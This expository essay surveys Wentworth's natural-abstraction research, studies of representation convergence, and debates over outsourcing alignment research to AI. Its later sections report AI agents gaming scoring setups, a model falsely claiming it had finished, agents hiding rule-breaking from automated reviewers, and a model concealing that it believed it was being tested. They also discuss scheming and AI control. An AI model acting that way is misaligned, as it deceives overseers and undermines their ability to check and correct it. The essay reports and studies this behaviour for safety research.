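Wentworth and Lorell then ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts contain hers. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two halves, X₁ and X₂. Alice can read her latent Λ exactly from either half, so Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Bob may think in quite different terms, but his latent Λ′ also makes the halves independent.

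Now fix any value of Bob's latent. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent as well. But these two quantities are always equal. Let p be the probability, given Bob's value, that Alice's latent equals some c. Then

p = P(f(X₁) = c and g(X₂) = c) = P(f(X₁) = c) · P(g(X₂) = c) = p².

So p must be 0 or 1. For each value of Bob's latent, Alice's can take only one value, which makes Λ a function of Λ′. A weaker condition would not guarantee this, because Bob might use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, and Alice's latent has to be a function of either one. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two concepts are the same apart from their labels.

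Real concepts meet the conditions only roughly, and Wentworth considered approximation the biggest weakness of his earlier mathematics. The new theorem handles it by measuring each failure in bits. If Bob's latent leaves the halves dependent by at most ε₁ bits, and either half leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂

bits of uncertainty about hers. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Alice's latent is whether heads or tails won in the first batch. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of doubt about that. Bob's latent is the bias, which makes the batches exactly independent, so it leaves at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of doubt. Someone who knew nothing would have a full bit.

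The bias is harder to handle because no finite number of flips determines all its decimal places, so Alice has to round it before the bound is useful. If she rounds coarsely, she can easily read the rounded bias from each half, but it no longer fully explains why the halves agree. If she rounds more finely, it explains the agreement better but is harder to read from each half.

The theorem also has demanding assumptions. The agents must agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into parts, and Bob's latent must account for everything the parts have in common. For many systems, no natural latent exists. Where one does, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it inside a network. Wentworth adds that he can use natural latents to work out which variables should appear in a high-level law, such as a gas law, but not the law itself.

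In their 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier work, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that his theorems fell well short of proving the hypothesis, that important terms lacked precise definitions, and that he had done too few experiments. The 2025 theorem answers the complaint about definitions fairly well, but it still doesn't show that trained networks form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell have only informal arguments that they do. One is that a system with limited capacity to pass on information would tend to keep the smallest summary that suffices.

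### Do networks converge?

As evidence that they do, Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks improve, they approach a common statistical model of reality. Huh's team showed pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Agreement rose with the language models' ability, but even the best pairs shared only about 16% of each item's nearest neighbours.

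Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that bigger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. On some measures of similarity, two unrelated networks score above zero, and the score rises with the number of dimensions in each. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks therefore have more chances to match by luck, with 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

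To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the two networks' responses were no longer matched by input. They recomputed the score many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once. The networks still agreed about which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not about the distances to those neighbours. Chance explains little of this agreement, since two unrelated networks would share only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures on which convergence survived differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

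The correction may be too strict. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the global trend can disappear because of the correction for choosing the best layers, and they consider global convergence an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports less encouraging results from language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Randomly initialised models resembled each other more than trained ones did, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from their shared architecture. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that models could agree because they pick up the same spurious correlations, so their agreement is poor evidence of a single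 underlying reality.

Agreement about neighbours gives Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis some support, because two networks that place the same photographs together may well be using similar categories. But these studies mostly compare networks with other networks, often trained on overlapping human data, and none of them tests for natural latents. The hypothesis remains plausible for everyday categories but largely untested for the concepts an alignment plan would need.

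### Objections to retargeting the search

Even if networks share many concepts with people, Wentworth's plan works only if one of those concepts is a good target and there is somewhere in the AI to put it. Commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubt both.

One commenter argues that concepts such as love and humour are natural for humans because of how human minds work, and may not be natural for an AI. A partial answer is that people are part of the world an AI learns about, so a model will predict jokes better if it represents what people find funny, even if it finds nothing funny itself. The commenter's next point is harder to answer. What people would value if they learned and reflected more also depends on human minds, and no training data record those values. Developers would need to direct the AI towards an indirect description of them. The commenter doubts that an AI would form such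 a concept by itself, or that anyone could search for it.

Another commenter thinks there may be no single place where a mind stores its goal. He imagines leaving a person alone on a well-supplied island for 50 years and editing their mind so that they work on one number theory problem the whole time. Eventually the person would ask why they were doing this. Nobody could simply remove the habit of asking why, because a mathematician needs it to judge which questions are worth pursuing. On this view, human values are spread across drives, habits, principles and relationships, and an advanced AI's values probably will be too.

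A third commenter replied that people can easily imagine having different goals, and can plan for them almost as well as for their own. The ability to plan therefore seems fairly separate from the goal, at least for a while. The critic agreed that this holds for about ten minutes of work. After several more hours of thought, he became somewhat more optimistic about longer periods, though he still found the idea "cursed".

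Wentworth says the last step of his plan depends on many trained systems developing a general-purpose search that someone could redirect. If they don't, he still expects his theory to greatly improve interpretability. So his mathematics could succeed without giving anyone a way to set an AI's goals.

### His forecasts and Anthropic's change of direction

In *The Plan*, at the end of 2021, Wentworth predicted that within about five years alignment would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and set of tools. He expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not anyone else adopted it. He also expected, or hoped, to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability.

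The algorithms were not ready on time. The failed image editor came about two years after that forecast, and Wentworth said it worked roughly as well as an earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits, though his goal was harder. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he reported that he and Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel on track, but also that they had achieved far more than he would have expected of two people in 2020. A year later, he still called the question of how networks represent patterns in their data "wide open". He cannot build his thermometer without an answer, so the five-year forecast has very probably failed as well. *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research agenda, estimates that the equivalent of only one to ten people work on it full time.

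At the end of 2024, Wentworth also predicted that the excitement about the new "reasoning" models was probably overblown and that, if so, an AI winter was likely within a year or so, but no winter came.

The largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where they could measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down,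 so overseers who read only the text may miss problems. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. A first language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

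Wentworth could fairly say that Anthropic's difficulty with full explanation is what he would expect from researchers who don't know the right units. The translator's success fits his view less well. It produces ordinary language, which he considers too ambiguous for a good instrument, and it works on language models. He thinks the field should mostly study image networks instead, because text is so far removed from the physical world. The translator also has an advantage over the imitated finger reports in his thermometer comparison, because its descriptions must contain enough information to rebuild the activation.

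That requirement doesn't make the description true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward faithful explanations. Two models could learn to pass information in words that mean something different to a human reader. Wentworth raised this problem in 2023, calling it an "extremely central subproblem" to check that a translation means what people think it means. Anthropic's researchers check important findings from such tools with other methods. The company already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

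## Handing alignment research to AI

Some researchers hope that AI itself will do most of the slow work on theory and interpretability. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call this approach a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Wentworth expects it to fail, mainly because the people in charge won't know what to ask for or whether they got it.

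### The client and the expert

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, since even three lines on a flat sheet can't all be perpendicular. The client still concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment will be in the client's position.

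The client's trouble starts with the request, because she doesn't know what she needs or which requests make sense. In Wentworth's example, a language model has proposed a plan, and someone asks it whether people will be happy with the outcome. The model produces the text that would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms that the model is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of those who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expects mistakes made in practice to be subtler.

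Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because it gives the client a competent and honest expert. A real client has to find one, which also takes some expertise. An AI developer has to choose which behaviour to prompt or reward, and a developer who can't tell expert writing on alignment from confident nonsense can't reliably reward the expert writing. The client in the sketch also doesn't realise that she has failed, so the test-and-fix loop never starts.

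Asking the AI what to watch out for may not help. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. The lord sees someone run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone, which looks no more dangerous than a shaman's ceremony. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode. Another says the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar, perhaps to find holes in the lord's defences. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could make the powder himself, but only by following a recipe he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

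The lord could still learn a good deal about which adviser to believe by having a servant throw a pinch of the powder on a fire. Small tests often settle disputes that onlookers can't follow. Alignment researchers may not have such a test, because a weak AI may not behave like a superintelligence in the ways that matter.

Wentworth expects even partial understanding of alignment to help in proportion, and he doesn't say that people must become full experts before they ask AI for help. If the boss in his example had thought about failures other than deception, he would have been more likely to catch the mistake, though the chance would still have been uncomfortably low. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to first study the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people, because that is the work they will have to judge.

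Better interfaces would also help. Pilots of one aeroplane kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the flap lever beside it. Adding a small rubber wheel to the gear lever solved the problem. But the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, and in alignment that takes the same expertise.

### Slop rather than scheming

Two years later, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth used this argument against a popular research priority. AI control research aims to prevent disaster even if an AI is scheming (deliberately deceiving its overseers to pursue its own goals). He thinks scheming by the first very useful AIs accounts for a fairly small part of the danger.

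In the disaster Wentworth considers most typical, a company builds an AI of roughly human ability that greatly speeds up research. Its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces slop, work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The team has experience only with weaker systems and can't test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life. The company adopts the answer and lets the AI improve itself, and people discover the error too late, if at all.

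Wentworth considers several precautions the team might take, such as asking the AI to attack its own proposal or to argue that the proposal will work. He expects this to produce arguments with subtle, lethal loopholes, because an argument that sounds good to these researchers is much easier to find than a solution. The team could also probe the AI and establish that it isn't scheming, but an honest AI can still be wrong.

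With more than two stages of AI, each generation has to solve the problem for the next. People need the first AI to do more than behave safely, because it also has to make the second one capable of aligning the third, and so on. Suppose there are five handovers, and each has a 90% chance of going right if the earlier ones did. Then all five go right with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The 90% figure is invented. A more capable AI might catch its predecessor's mistakes, but it might also share them if developers trained both in similar ways.

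Bowkis and colleagues at AISI reach a similar conclusion. They argue that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next system is safe, even if they aren't scheming, because the research includes many tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge badly. These tasks include deciding what a result on a weak model implies about a dangerous one, and combining results whose errors may be related. For example, suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests' errors are independent, the model passes all five with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five have the same flaw, the probability could be as high as 20%.

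People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval doesn't remove the mistakes that reviewers miss. They also report that when developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical side of alignment, suggested in 2026 that honest mistakes may be a more serious problem than failures like these. Users notice when an AI doesn't really try, even on easy tasks. If developers fix that, they may be left with AIs that try but fail at the hard parts of alignment, and produce solutions that look good to people and to the AIs themselves.

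Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is a leading advocate of AI control research, replied to Wentworth's 2025 essay. He called it a reasonable account of control's limitations, but found it very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research. He thinks it is plainly useful to stop early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, and that anyone who wants to ignore that danger has to show why. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of the control problem.

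About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found the source of their disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

They may be closer in practice than this suggests. Wentworth calls 2–20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI succeeds at scheming, and he puts the chance of a good outcome below half. If the total risk is 50%, scheming accounts for 4–40% of it, and somewhat less if the total is higher. The upper part of that range would easily justify devoting a fifth of the field's effort to scheming.

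### Is checking easier than inventing?

The main objection to Wentworth's argument is that people can check ideas they could never have thought of. A LessWrong reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* calls this the main source of hope for outsourcing and complains that Wentworth doesn't fully engage with it. The reviewer argues that if people mostly couldn't check such ideas, open debate would not favour good ideas, and someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else.

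The reviewer accepts part of Wentworth's case. Developers could train an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but they are amateurs at alignment research and could not easily tell whether the training had carried over to it. A reckless company might also follow its AI's reckless plans. The reviewer thinks outsourcing could achieve something if developers move one step at a time, reflect on each proposal and have strong safeguards against deception. Nobody yet knows how to build those safeguards.

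How much easier checking is depends on the claim. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Frank Nelson Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors of 2^67 − 1, but anyone can check them with one multiplication. A claim that an AI design has no fatal flaw is harder to check, because the checker has to look for a flaw in every situation the AI might meet. Finding one may take as much ingenuity as designing the system did. A proof would spare the checker this search, but somebody would first have to say exactly what it should prove.

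Another objection is that if people can't judge an AI's alignment research, they can't judge their own either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He points out that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment unaided seems to assume that they would recognise a solution. Wentworth answers that people become better judges as they understand the problem better. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people should wait before using AI, since they may also learn from checking its proposals. Carlsmith gives a different reason for caution. Researchers usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they may have much less evidence of this for an AI.

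He is more hopeful than Wentworth because he divides alignment research by how people can check it. Some of it tries to improve a number, such as how often a model flatters users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which people run experiments, interpret them and test the predictions that follow. Scientists have a good record of judging such work, as mathematicians do of judging proofs. The difficult part is what he calls conceptual research, such as describing a threat nobody can yet test for or making the overall case that a system is safe. People can check this work only by thinking and arguing, and philosophy and politics suggest that they often fail to agree.

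Carlsmith would automate experimental work first. He would then run large numbers of experiments to test ways of judging conceptual work, and to learn when an AI that is reliable on checkable tasks stays reliable on others. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a safe AI researcher as good as the top human experts without major new conceptual advances. Wentworth would object that people still have to decide whether those experiments are evidence about superintelligence, which is a conceptual question. Carlsmith agrees that any safety case is partly conceptual, but they disagree about how far ordinary experiments can reduce the part that can't be checked.

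### Automated research in 2026

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem with a clear score. A small, weak language model labels examples, and the agents have to train a stronger model on these imperfect labels. The set-up stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

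(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model got 60% right and the strong model would get 80% right with correct labels, a score of 0.5 would mean that the strong model got 70% right with the weak model's labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

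The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On the coding problems, they bypassed both models by running the programs to see which ones worked. The agents found new tricks after the researchers patched the set-up.

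Wen and colleagues say they understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. This supports the reviewer's principle, at least for methods that people can still follow. Wen and colleagues expect the agents' ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward only results. They also conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good tests, which is close to Wentworth's point about knowing what to ask.

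Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then had AI agents work directly on alignment faults. For each of ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, five Claude agents spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that would reduce it in a small model. Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks and scored zero unless it improved results on all of them. For all ten faults, the model trained with the agents' top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

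For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human proposals closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

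Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. This counts against Wentworth's claim that human understanding is the bottleneck, at least after people have written the tests. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, they found methods that didn't generalise, so the results depended heavily on people's choice of benchmarks. A monitoring system found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and in some of these an agent hid from the automated reviewer that it had broken a rule.

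Anthropic also tested one step of Wentworth's chain on a small scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to fix ten faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only those ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

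AI has had its most spectacular success on a question that people had stated precisely long before. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified a proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People could know that the proof was correct without following those lines, as long as they knew that the formal statement matched Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it would mean for an AI to be aligned. Wentworth's search for exact definitions looks more valuable if AI can prove almost anything people manage to state. But AI this good at mathematics may also help to find the definitions, and the people who judge its suggestions will again have to rely on arguments alone.

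AI does worse on less tidy work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

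Epoch's staff could see these faults because they knew the work well, which fits Wentworth's advice to clients. The benchmarks did not show the difference between the two models. The models also rated their own output above better human work, so a company that lets AI grade AI research may approve a lot of slop.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the same divide in software engineering. It forecast that by the end of 2026, AIs would succeed half the time on some tasks that take people years, if the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. Alignment research includes tasks like that, and the experiments by Wen, Chen and their colleagues suggest that companies should already hand many of them to AIs. The experiments provide much less evidence about the judgements that worry Wentworth, because people had already decided what to measure.

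### How much time is left

Wentworth's research programme is slow compared with progress in AI. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he wrote that he would change strategy substantially only if about 18 to 24 months remained. He doesn't expect to solve the whole problem by then, but he thinks even partial progress on the foundations is worth more than other work, because it also improves interpretability and helps people ask AI the right questions. When time runs short, he would "slap something together" from the best understanding available. He expects that to take less than a year, with the rest of the 18 to 24 months allowing for delays and a little iteration. Ideally, he adds, someone would always be working on such an emergency version.

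At the end of 2025, Wentworth accepted in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that short timelines would mean outsourcing some work to AI. He still expected human understanding to be the main bottleneck, because people have to tell slop from real progress. He and Lorell planned to keep working on the foundations until "very late in the game".

That point may now be close. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research.

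If the remaining progress also comes twice as fast, someone who at the end of 2024 expected dangerous AI in five years would have had about 18 months left in November 2026, rather than three years. By Wentworth's rule, that person should already have changed strategy. Someone who had expected it in ten years would still have about four years left and could carry on. Progress could slow from double speed or accelerate further.

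The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows when the deadline is. A researcher who waits until 18 months clearly remain will probably switch too late, which is a reason to start on the emergency version earlier. But Wentworth made his estimate in 2023, and AI agents may now let him build that version in much less than a year. The agents would save him less time in deciding whether it was safe to use.
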